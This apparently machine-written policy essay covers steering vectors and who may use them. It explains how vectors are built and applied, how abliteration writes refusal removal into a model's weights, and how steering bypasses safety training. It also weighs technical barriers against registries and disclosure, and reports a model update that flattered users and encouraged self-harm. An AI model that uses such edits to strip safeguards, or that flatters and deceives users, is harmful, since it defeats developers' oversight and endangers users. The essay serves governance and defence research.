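# Controlling Access to Tools That Manipulate AI Models' Internal Representations

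## What steering tools do and what access they need

Steering changes what an AI language model does by altering the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. It requires no retraining. Researchers first used the technique to study how models work internally. Others now use it to customise models, for instance to make them write more formally or flatter their users less. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards or bias its answers on some subject without users noticing, so governments, AI developers and the platforms that distribute models have reason to care who can use it.

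A steering tool is anything that lets someone change a model's behavior by manipulating its internal representations. It can be a piece of code, a file containing one list of numbers, or a website with a setting for steering strength. Most of these tools are small and cheap, but steering also requires access to the model's internals, which is scarce. Some people have full access, while others have none.

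### How a model turns text into numbers

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Braun (2025) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number, so "cat" might become 1777. The model then looks up a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists and mixes in information from other tokens, so the list for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

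A model's weights are numbers, set in training, that determine how it computes, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it produces when it applies those weights to a particular text, and they last only as long as the computation does. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model used in much steering research, has about 7 billion weights and produces a list of 4,096 activations for each token at each of its 32 layers.

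Two numbers fix a point on a map, and 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the same arithmetic applies. Suppose someone runs formal and casual versions of many sentences through a model, and the points for the formal versions are consistently shifted from those for the casual versions in roughly the same direction. That shared direction serves as the model's internal representation of formality, meaning the pattern of activations by which the model encodes the concept. Researchers first noticed this effect in the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

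The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts correspond roughly to directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. Experiments have found usable directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and several other traits, which supports the weak version. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false, because researchers have also found concepts that lie along curves or in nested shells, and directions that overlap, so that pushing along one also causes movement along the other. Steering works by pushing along a direction, so it can hardly work well for a trait that does not have one.

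### Making a steering vector and applying it

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the trait of interest. For impatience, one of Braun's pairs offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. Software runs both copies through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts one list from the other. Whatever the two copies share, such as subject and wording, cancels out. Braun repeats this for 250 pairs and takes the average, which evens out the accidents of any one pair. The result is the steering vector:

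vector = average activation on texts with the trait − average activation on texts without it

To apply it, software adds the vector to the activations at that layer each time the model produces a token:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

A positive strength gives more of the trait and a negative strength gives less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives the same two formulas. It adds that the direction can also come from other sources, such as a simple classifier trained to detect the trait in a model's activations.

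Formality is a harmless and realistic example. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the features of style that researchers have steered. A toy model might have three activations instead of 4,096, with averages of (2.2, 2.6, 1.0) on formal texts and (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) on casual texts. Subtracting the casual averages from the formal ones gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), which has length 2. Dividing by 2 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

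Now the model processes a new sentence and arrives at the activation (2, 1, 0). To measure how formal it is, multiply each entry by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. To take the formality out, subtract 2 × the direction:

(2, 1, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

The same measurement now gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Adding 1 × the direction to the original activation would instead have given (2.6, 1.8, 0), which measures 3.0, and the model would have written a more formal sentence than it was going to.

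The right amount to subtract varies from token to token. Another token in the same text might have the activation (0.5, 0.25, 3), which measures 0.5 along the direction. Subtracting 2 × the direction there brings the measurement down to −1.5, well past neutral and into slang. Some methods therefore measure each token and subtract exactly that amount, so that every token ends at zero. Others add the same vector to every token, even though this overshoots on some.

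A steering vector is specific to the model that produced it. Another model has different weights and often a different number of activations, and there is no reason to expect it to represent formality in the same place. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors as model-dependent for this reason. Getting the same effect in a second model normally requires repeating the procedure, which takes little effort. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, lists among the approach's advantages that it needs few examples and adds negligible computation when the model runs.

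### Writing the change into the weights

The methods described so far leave the weights unchanged, so switching off the software restores the original model. But the same kind of change can also be made permanent by editing the weights. Wehner and colleagues treat the two approaches as branches of one field because both act on a model's internal representations.

A layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a table of weights and then, in many models, adds a fixed list called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that adding strength × vector to the result is the same as adding it to the bias. Anyone who makes that edit to the bias once therefore gets the steered behaviour on every later request.

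The method that measures a trait and removes exactly that amount folds into the weights even more neatly. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that the removal is itself a multiplication, so an editor can combine it with the layer's own multiplication in advance and store the product. The edited model then needs no extra computation when it runs. The same paper maintains that a constant addition cannot be folded into the weights this way. This is mostly compatible with Xu and colleagues, because a table of weights only scales its input and cannot supply a constant, but a bias can. If a layer has no bias, the editor has to add one. *WAQS* (2026) presents a more elaborate rule, whose push depends on the input, and shows that it still folds into the weights without training.

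The result is a modified model, a version of a released model that someone other than its developer has changed. It looks like any other model file and needs no steering software to run. The best-known edit of this kind is abliteration, which changes a model so that it no longer refuses requests. Anyone who downloads a modified model gets the changed behaviour, whether or not they have been told about it.

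### How steering differs from prompting and from further training

People mostly adapt models in two other ways, by writing instructions into the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of what they want. Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's possible behaviours to a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the ground, a prompt picks the starting point, and steering deflects the path of something already moving.

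Prompting requires only a text box, but small changes in phrasing or in the order of examples can change the outcome. Fine-tuning gives steadier results on the target task, but it requires data, computing power and some skill. Its effects are hard to undo, and it can unintentionally degrade other abilities. Steering falls between the two. It needs no training run, and an operator can turn it on or off or adjust its strength for each request. Ostermann and colleagues argue that because steering is applied while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, it is harder to establish afterwards who changed what.

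Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce the activations that steering produces. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces its own activations, so the activations that prompts can reach are isolated points in a continuous space. A steered activation almost surely falls between those points, and even a vector designed to hit one of them misses at the next token. Tests on three open-weight models agreed with the proof. Mishra and colleagues conclude that success in steering a model does not show that an ordinary user could get the same behaviour by prompting. That warning is fair, but the theorem concerns exact internal states, and a prompt may still produce the same words through different activations.

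The line between steering and fine-tuning is less clear. Xu and colleagues express steering and two common forms of fine-tuning as variants of one equation that differ only in which weights or biases they adjust. When they varied the strength of each method on the same model, the resulting curves were very similar. A rule that covered "steering" but exempted "fine-tuning" would have to treat these closely related methods differently.

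### How reliable steering is

Steering tends to work on average but fails in many individual cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven ways of wording the contrasting texts. Every wording moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the vector moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of the individual questions. That share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. Steering worked where the differences between paired texts all pointed in roughly the same direction and failed where they scattered, which is what one would expect if only some traits have a clean direction.

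Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that for three of the four traits they tested, the standard vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding it pushed the model towards the opposite of the trait. They trace much of the problem to a small part of the vector, typically 1% to 5% of its squared length, which lies along directions where a tiny change greatly alters the output. Removing that part improved free-form text in all 25 conditions they compared. However, they built each vector from only 20 pairs of texts. Braun and colleagues had found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples differ a great deal from one sample to the next, so the small sample may explain some of the problem.

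Results look better with more data and carefully chosen settings. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built vectors for seven behaviours in four models, using between 204 and 900 pairs, then chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average gain was almost the same on both sets (0.125 and 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1), while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Careful tuning does not make every method work, however. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering techniques on up to 36 models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

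The kind of trait matters as well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a model of 8 billion weights towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with simply asking the same model to behave that way. An AI judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
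| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In Bas and Novak's interpretation, steering can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge. A vector for Curie, for example, may make the model sound more like a scientist without making it draw on the facts of her life. Steering had inconsistent effects on formatting, working well for double spacing but not for capital letters.

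Steering at high strength degrades a model's output. In the same experiments, the trait grew stronger as steering increased, peaked at a moderate setting and then faded because the text became incoherent. Coherence scores averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average covers all the trials, so it probably includes strengths that no sensible user would choose, but the overall pattern is not in much doubt. Xu and colleagues found that a model's usefulness is highest near zero strength and declines as steering grows stronger in either direction. They suggest that strong steering moves the activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle in training, so those layers produce nonsense.

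Raj tested how far models can be steered before they lose too much knowledge and reasoning ability. The tests involved increasing and decreasing each of seven behaviours in four models, which made 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the most effective setting that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit set in advance. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 cases had no usable setting, and only 9 of the remaining 24 held up on fresh questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 held up. Raising the limit to five points added little, with 43 of 56 holding up.

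Even the interventions chosen under the three-point limit did damage that the three tests had not detected. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, although the set was small and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Effects on multiple-choice questions also carried over unevenly to ordinary prose, where flattery rose and fell as intended but invented facts became somewhat more common whichever direction Raj steered in. Wehner and colleagues had listed low impact on general ability as an advantage of steering. That looks optimistic given Raj's results, at least for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. There is much less evidence for large models.

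These side effects can also affect a model's safeguards, even when the person steering meant only to change something harmless, such as tone. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector that works on one task or kind of text may not work on another, so a test in one setting gives limited assurance about others.

### Who has the access that steering needs

Steering requires white-box access, which is the ability to read and change a model's activations or weights. Who has this access depends mainly on how the developer released the model.

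A closed model is available only through an interface that its developer runs. Customers send and receive text, and the weights never leave the developer's machines. The developer can steer the model as it likes. Mishra and colleagues mention that Anthropic steered its own Claude 4.5 during safety testing. Customers can steer a closed model only if the developer builds a control for it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most of the experiments above used open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Anyone with a copy has complete white-box access and can use it without anyone else knowing. A university department can obtain the necessary hardware; Braun used the servers available in Tübingen. Inference providers, companies that run a model on their own machines for paying users, also have this access. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes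 an add-on for vLLM, a program for serving models, that lets an operator set the vector, the layers and the strength separately for each request. The provider's customers see only the model's text output, much as they would with a closed model.

Some services let the public steer models. Neuronpedia, a research website, runs several open-weight models and lets visitors steer them with ready-made directions or their own vectors, at whatever strength they choose. Visitors can search more than 50 million directions. The site's code is public, and Neuronpedia invites others to set up their own copies, private if they wish, with their own models. Goodfire, a company, offered a commercial service called Ember. According to its guide, *Quickstart*, customers with an access key could adjust a model's internal features and save the altered version. Goodfire deprecated the interface in February 2026,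 according to AI Engineer, a conference site.

### What a policy could control

A policy on steering has to control access to at least one of five things: the weights, the code, the vector file, the modified model or the hosted service.

The weights are the most powerful of these to control, because nobody can make or use a vector without them or a service built on them. Controlling them means deciding whether to publish a model at all, so it affects everyone who uses open-weight models for reasons unrelated to steering. There is far less to control in the code. Its central operation is one addition, and the same software often has other uses. For example, the add-on for vLLM also records activations for study without changing them.

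A vector file holds a few thousand numbers and is smaller than a photograph. It is useless without the model it came from, and a person can't tell from the numbers which trait they affect. Few of these files come with a standard description. Ostermann and colleagues would like to see libraries of ready-made vectors for common tasks, which would make the files easier to find and perhaps easier to label. A modified model is much larger because it contains a full set of weights. People usually get one from a host, a platform that stores models or tools for others to download, and the host can label a file or remove it. The operator of a hosted service can refuse customers, keep records and shut the service down, but anyone with an open-weight model can start another.

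Three broad policies use these points of control differently. The first would restrict steering tools through technical barriers, such as keeping weights closed, giving white-box access only to approved users, or building models whose safeguards survive tampering. The second would allow the tools but require the people who make, distribute or deploy them to register, disclose what they have changed and take responsibility for the consequences. The third would leave the tools open to everyone and regulate harmful use.

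## The case for technical barriers

Supporters of technical barriers begin with the fact that a developer can publish private model weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" for this reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

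A developer's usual protections are input and output filters, identity checks, and logs of who asked for what. These run alongside the model on machines the developer controls. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without these protections and can steer it with any tool that exists now or appears later. The developer therefore has to protect the model before release, either by building protections into the weights or by limiting who receives the weights.

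The other main argument is that a barrier does not depend on the user's honesty. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a model usually judges whether a request is legitimate from the request itself, which the user wrote. A user can invent a profession, or split a request that the model would refuse into several questions that each look like homework. Registries and disclosure rules have a similar weakness because they rely on people to admit that they changed a model.

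### Keeping the internals behind an interface

The simplest barrier is to keep the model closed. The developer withholds the weights and offers a hosted service that gives customers no access to the activations, so they cannot add a steering vector. This also makes the code and the vector files useless to outsiders. It stops everyone from a curious student to a professional team unless they steal the weights, but it does not stop the developer's own staff.

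Some steering researchers want this kind of protection. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering raised a model's score for inventing facts by more than 60 points out of 100 compared with prompting, and they concluded that anyone who can reach a model's activations can bypass its safety training without retraining it. They ask for "securing model weights and activation interfaces in open-weights deployments". Nobody can secure weights that are already public, so the request makes more sense for inference providers, which can decide whether customers may set a steering vector or only send text. Customers could still download the same model and steer it themselves. Bas and Novak also say their results can help with defense, because knowing how deception or flattery appears in the activations helps developers build monitors that detect it.

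A provider can offer more than text access without giving up the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 policy statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning a model on a customer's own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines accepts that this lets a malicious customer do more harm than text access would. But the provider can monitor what customers do, keep some guardrails running and cut off their access. A provider could offer steering in the same way and record every vector a customer applies.

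Casper and colleagues describe several more unusual arrangements. In a split deployment, users run some of a model's layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest, so the two sides must exchange data for every token. Users could presumably still steer the layers they hold. Hardware locking ties a model to certified chips. A developer could also release a model in encrypted form and keep sole control of the step that encrypts each input, but existing software can do this only for models with tens of millions of weights. Casper and colleagues see all of these as possible steps toward an open release, but consider the last two useful only in niche applications.

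### Managed access and staged release

Managed access means giving white-box access only to approved users, under conditions. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes leaving most models open and managing access to those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as scientists can obtain sensitive records from UK Biobank or from dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, if they accept its security rules. Alternatively, researchers could work in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them experiment on a model without receiving its weights. A sandbox would suit steering research only if it exposed the model's activations as well as its text.

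Managed downloads restrict who can download a model's weights, while a sandbox provides access through a hosted service. Both stop anonymous users and anyone who fails the vetting. They still rely partly on trust, since an approved researcher may be careless or lie about a project's purpose. A sandbox operator can close that person's account, but like an open release, a leaked copy of the weights cannot be recalled.

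Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have white-box access before the public does, and compares their work to crash-testing cars. It argues that the field knows how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could study open weights directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) supports full access for auditors because testing a model only through its text does not show what it could do after someone has modified it. The Institute considers full-access audits and training-data filtering the two most important techniques available.

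Staged release widens access over time. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that might start with text access for a small group, then move to monitored public access and eventually to open weights, with hosted fine-tuning somewhere in between. At each stage people can prepare for the next. Security teams with early access can patch their systems, and those who can fine-tune the model can build tools that detect attacks. Monitored public use shows what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are removed. The company does not promise that every model will reach the last stage, and it has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to advance.

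For steering, the last stage, open weights, matters most because it gives everyone access to the activations. If a release reaches that stage, staging has only delayed public steering, and its value depends on how people use the delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, present this as an example of staged release. Two weeks may be enough to patch some urgent flaws, but it is very little time to learn how the public might misuse a model.

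### Model parts that answer only authorised users

Managed access usually applies to a whole model. In 2025, Wybitul proposed that developers instead control access to parts of a model, so that everyone could use it for ordinary purposes but only verified specialists could use its most sensitive knowledge.

In Wybitul's example, a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need to know this, but so might someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system, and both would use the same words. The model has been trained to be helpful, so it begins to answer. Because the question involves virology, a gate inside the model opens and switches on a small module that holds specialist virology knowledge. A separate mechanism detects that the gate has opened, immediately checks the user's credentials, and stops the answer if the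 user lacks the required authorisation.

The module would get its knowledge through gradient routing, a training method that controls which weights each example can change. Only examples of advanced virology would adjust the virology module, whereas in ordinary training every example can adjust the whole model. Further training would make the gate open whenever such material came up. Wybitul expects the model to rely on the module for specialist answers, which would make the gate a good detector. A gate inside the model would also avoid a weakness of the separate filter programs that companies already use to detect risky content. These filters are often less capable than the model they monitor and can miss content that the model can interpret.

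Wybitul suggests starting with two levels of access. Most uses would require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking. When the system could not determine whether an answer fell into a restricted category, it would let the model continue but keep more detailed logs for review. It would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. Wybitul acknowledges drawbacks, including false alarms and harm to privacy and fairness. He did not build or test the system.

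Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a related design called GRAM. They start from the observation that the safest way to give groups of users different capabilities would be to train a separate model for each group, leaving out whatever that group should not have. Five groups would then require five expensive training runs. GRAM approximates this with one. Each layer has a large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. The layer adds their outputs together:

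layer output = core + a × virology + b × cybersecurity + c × nuclear physics + d × Lisp

The operator sets each of a, b, c and d to 1 or 0, so one model offers 16 combinations. During training, virology texts always adjust the virology module but adjust the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment on realistic data). Letting them adjust the core more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the knowledge in place when the module is off. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, switching a module off gave roughly the same result as never training on its texts.

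In GRAM, the operator, rather than an automatic gate, chooses the settings according to who the user is. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) applies a similar principle to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised parts, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers train routers to produce good answers efficiently, not to enforce rules about who may use which expert. The design therefore hides the private experts from the router unless the request comes with valid authentication.

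While a company runs one of these models itself, the barrier stops users without credentials, but it does little against someone who has the complete weights and can turn on any module. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model. The barrier would then apply to everyone who downloads the weights, at least until someone trained the knowledge back in. They warn that dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with useful knowledge to separate cleanly. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

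### Training that makes safeguards hard to remove

Developers who plan to publish a complete model can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive deliberate changes to a model's activations or weights. Ordinary refusal training provides little tamper resistance, partly because refusal, like formality in the earlier example, often lies along a direction that someone editing the model can find.

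*Fool's Gold* (2026) briefly surveys defences. One spreads refusal over many positions in an answer instead of concentrating it at the start. Another removes refusal directions during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse in some other way. A third trains the model against a simulated attack on its most vulnerable layer, and a fourth, known as circuit breakers, diverts the activations that come before a harmful answer. *INSEP* (2026) aims to defend specifically against abliteration by making the refusal direction inseparable, so that an editor cannot simply remove it. *Fool's Gold* itself instead assumes that someone will succeed in removing the refusals, and tries to ensure that the content they get is deceptive.

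The practical aim is to make tampering harder. Casper and colleagues state that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make this sufficiently laborious. Tse and colleagues want removing the safeguards to take an effort closer to that of retraining the model from scratch. Because this barrier acts on the weights, existing steering code and vector files would have less effect on the safeguards if it worked, and fewer usable modified models would circulate.

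It is harder to say whom a technical barrier would stop. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers working on a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. A modest defence might stop the ordinary users and some of the developers. But a professional team needs to remove a model's defence only once and can then publish the result for everyone else. A defence therefore has to withstand the most capable group willing to share its work, and current methods are far from doing so.

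### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes texts about a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns much about it. A typical filter scores each document and discards those that score above some threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Mistakes can waste a long training run because a developer may notice them only at the end.

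Unlike the other barriers, filtering a model's training data could make steering less useful without restricting the steering tools. If Bas and Novak are right that steering cannot supply missing knowledge, someone could steer a filtered model into answering every question about, say, dangerous viruses and still get poor answers, because the weights would lack the knowledge. Filtering would stop people with little expertise or few resources, but not someone who can collect the missing texts and train the model on them, or who supplies the relevant documents in the prompt.

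Filtering also does little about steering that requires no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the same distinction. Filtering would not remove anything a company needed to bias a model towards its own products or make it flatter users more. Hacking is also a difficult case, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it.

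Developers of biological models already filter in this way. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. For closed language models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility of offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, which would combine filtering with managed access.

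In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternate ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge, using medicine as a harmless test topic. In a model with 1 billion weights, adding the knowledge back took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Their method builds in tamper resistance during the main training run, whereas most earlier methods add it afterwards.

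### Testing before release, and whether to release at all

These barriers are of little use if developers do not know how well they work on their own models. In July 2026, Adam Hadley, the founder and director of Tech Against Terrorism, proposed that any developer planning to publish the weights of a frontier model should first try to remove the model's guardrails and publish the result. If the guardrails can be removed and the model is highly capable, the right response may be a controlled release or no release. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test.

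Two developers have done something close to it. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before releasing it in 2025, and as of March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a published test of that kind. Thinking Machines later trained versions of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then measured what they could do. It found no new uplift (help beyond what people could already get) over existing open-weight models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. But these tests address a slightly different question from Hadley's. Thinking Machines assumed that refusals can be removed and measured how dangerous the model would then be, while Hadley also wants to know how hard they are to remove. Both matter, because how strong a model's guardrails need to be depends on how dangerous it would be without them.

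A good test would also have to cover steering. Casper and colleagues note that most research on tampering deals with fine-tuning, but that a full assessment should include steering and direct edits to the weights. Tse and colleagues likewise list changes to activations among the attacks that developers should simulate. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a framework for such tests, in which the attacker has full white-box access. It counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. Without the second condition, a test might count an attack as successful when the model agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful answers.

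Supporters of barriers disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Hadley defends open-weight models, which let countries and institutions run capable systems under their own laws, and wants more engineering so that developers can publish them safely. Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and expects that some models it holds back now could become safe to publish as defences improve. The UK AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems the "lifeblood" of open research, but lists keeping high-risk systems closed as one available strategy. The Centre for Future Generations asks whether some future models will be too capable for any open tier. It accepts that withholding them would leave most of the world without access, but thinks this may still be the safest course.

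Tse and colleagues sort release decisions into three zones. A model falls in the green zone, and the developer can publish it, if the risk is broadly acceptable even after other people have removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. They would set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because more people can modify them and nobody can supervise every copy.

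Much of the disagreement is about what a new model should be compared with. Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling partly because models of similar or greater strength were already available for download, so one more was unlikely to add material risk. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but a developer that compares its model only with the latest open-weight rival will miss the total increase in risk. Tse and colleagues point out that small increases can add up over many releases, even when each one looks acceptable on its own.

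## The case for registries, disclosure and accountability

The second policy starts from the fact that steering is already public. The method is in the research literature, the code is free, and people have already downloaded the models it works on, so it is too late for technical barriers to prevent the steering of those models.

Many people would also lose something useful if steering became hard to get. Researchers use it to test cause and effect. Barez and colleagues explain that if pushing along a direction consistently changes some behaviour, that is evidence that the internal representation helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for using the same methods to build models that are safe, predictable and easy to personalise.

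Supporters of registries, disclosure and accountability would leave the tools available but place duties on people whose use of them affects others. The most defensible version of this policy would exempt a student who steers a model on a laptop. Duties would begin when someone publishes a steering vector, distributes a modified model or offers a steered model to users.

The duty is mainly to keep records, because it is hard for anyone else to recover the information later. Nobody can tell what a vector file or a modified model does by looking at it, and steering at run time leaves no lasting trace. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes the similar point that training involves chance and so cannot be reconstructed afterwards, and it treats the record made at the time as the only authoritative account. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues,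 2025) lists registration and disclosure among the instruments available to regulators, and notes that technical details can decide which of them works.

This section covers four measures: a registry, documentation that accompanies each file, disclosure by companies that steer the models they serve, and legal duties for makers, hosts and inference providers. Only some of the published proposals mention steering. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) is about steering by providers, but the main proposals for registries, model documentation and inventories of AI components are about whole models, so they apply to steering tools only by analogy.

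### A registry of modified models and steering tools

Under a registry scheme, anyone who publishes a steering tool or a modified model must submit an entry to the body that runs the registry, which could be a government agency or a host. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for frontier models, the most capable ones. Each national government would keep a central database, and developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. An entry would include the developer's contact details, the model's size and purpose, the data and computing power used to train it, whether the weights are public, and the results of any tests the developer ran. Developers would check their entries twice a year. Business customers would have to confirm that a model was registered before using it.

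McKernon and colleagues want governments to start with a registry that records which models exist. It would not license models or set safety standards, because they consider AI safety testing too immature for that. They point out that registration is routine in other industries. The United States registers medical devices, and the European Union registers chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Ordinary company registration requires a company to name someone who can receive the legal papers that begin a lawsuit. An entry for a modified model would likewise give an injured person or a worried customer somebody to contact.

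The plan does not fit steering well, because it selects models largely by scale. One of its sample thresholds is 10^26 arithmetic operations during training, with a lower one of 10^23 for models that specialise in dangerous fields or demonstrably help with them. Once a model is registered, a new version generally needs a full entry only if it exceeds the most capable member of its family by some margin, such as 20%, in size, training data, computing power or a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer only reports its name. A steering vector leaves a model's size and training data unchanged and takes very little computing power to make. A steered version could therefore appear in the registry only by name, even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests. The duty to register also falls on developers, but the people who modify open-weight models often have no connection to them.

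A steering registry would need a different test for what must be registered. New York City's register of algorithmic tools, which McKernon and colleagues also describe, covers tools that support city agencies' decisions and have a material effect on the public. A similar test for steering would depend on what a change does and whom it reaches. The registry would also have to be selective, because no agency could usefully read an entry for every model on Hugging Face, a widely used host. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts the number of models there at more than two million.

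One workable arrangement would have two levels. Hosts would collect a short entry for every vector or modified model they store, listing the maker, the exact base model, the intended change and a fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents). The government would require a full entry only where the change weakens safeguards, affects a very capable model or reaches a large number of people. McKernon and colleagues would make the list of registered models public and keep most of the details confidential. Confidentiality matters even more for steering, because a public catalogue of vectors that weaken safeguards would help people find vectors to misuse.

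### Documentation that travels with the file

Unlike a registry entry, which the registry holds, documentation comes with the vector or modified model, and the maker owes it to whoever downloads the file. On Hugging Face, this documentation is usually a model card, a page that describes the model.

Most model cards are little help with safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card, but only 376 had any fields about safety, and these often contained a general warning with no account of what anyone had tested. The most popular models were no better documented than the others. Safety information varied mainly with the developer, so user demand alone does not seem to be producing good documentation.

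*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) studied people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who use them. Users wanted better documentation and more transparency, while publishers cared more about efficiency and consistent version numbers. Both groups ranked undocumented base models and records scattered over several sites as the worst obstacles to tracing where a model came from. Publishers would have to write the documentation but want it less than users do, which is a fairly good argument for requiring it.

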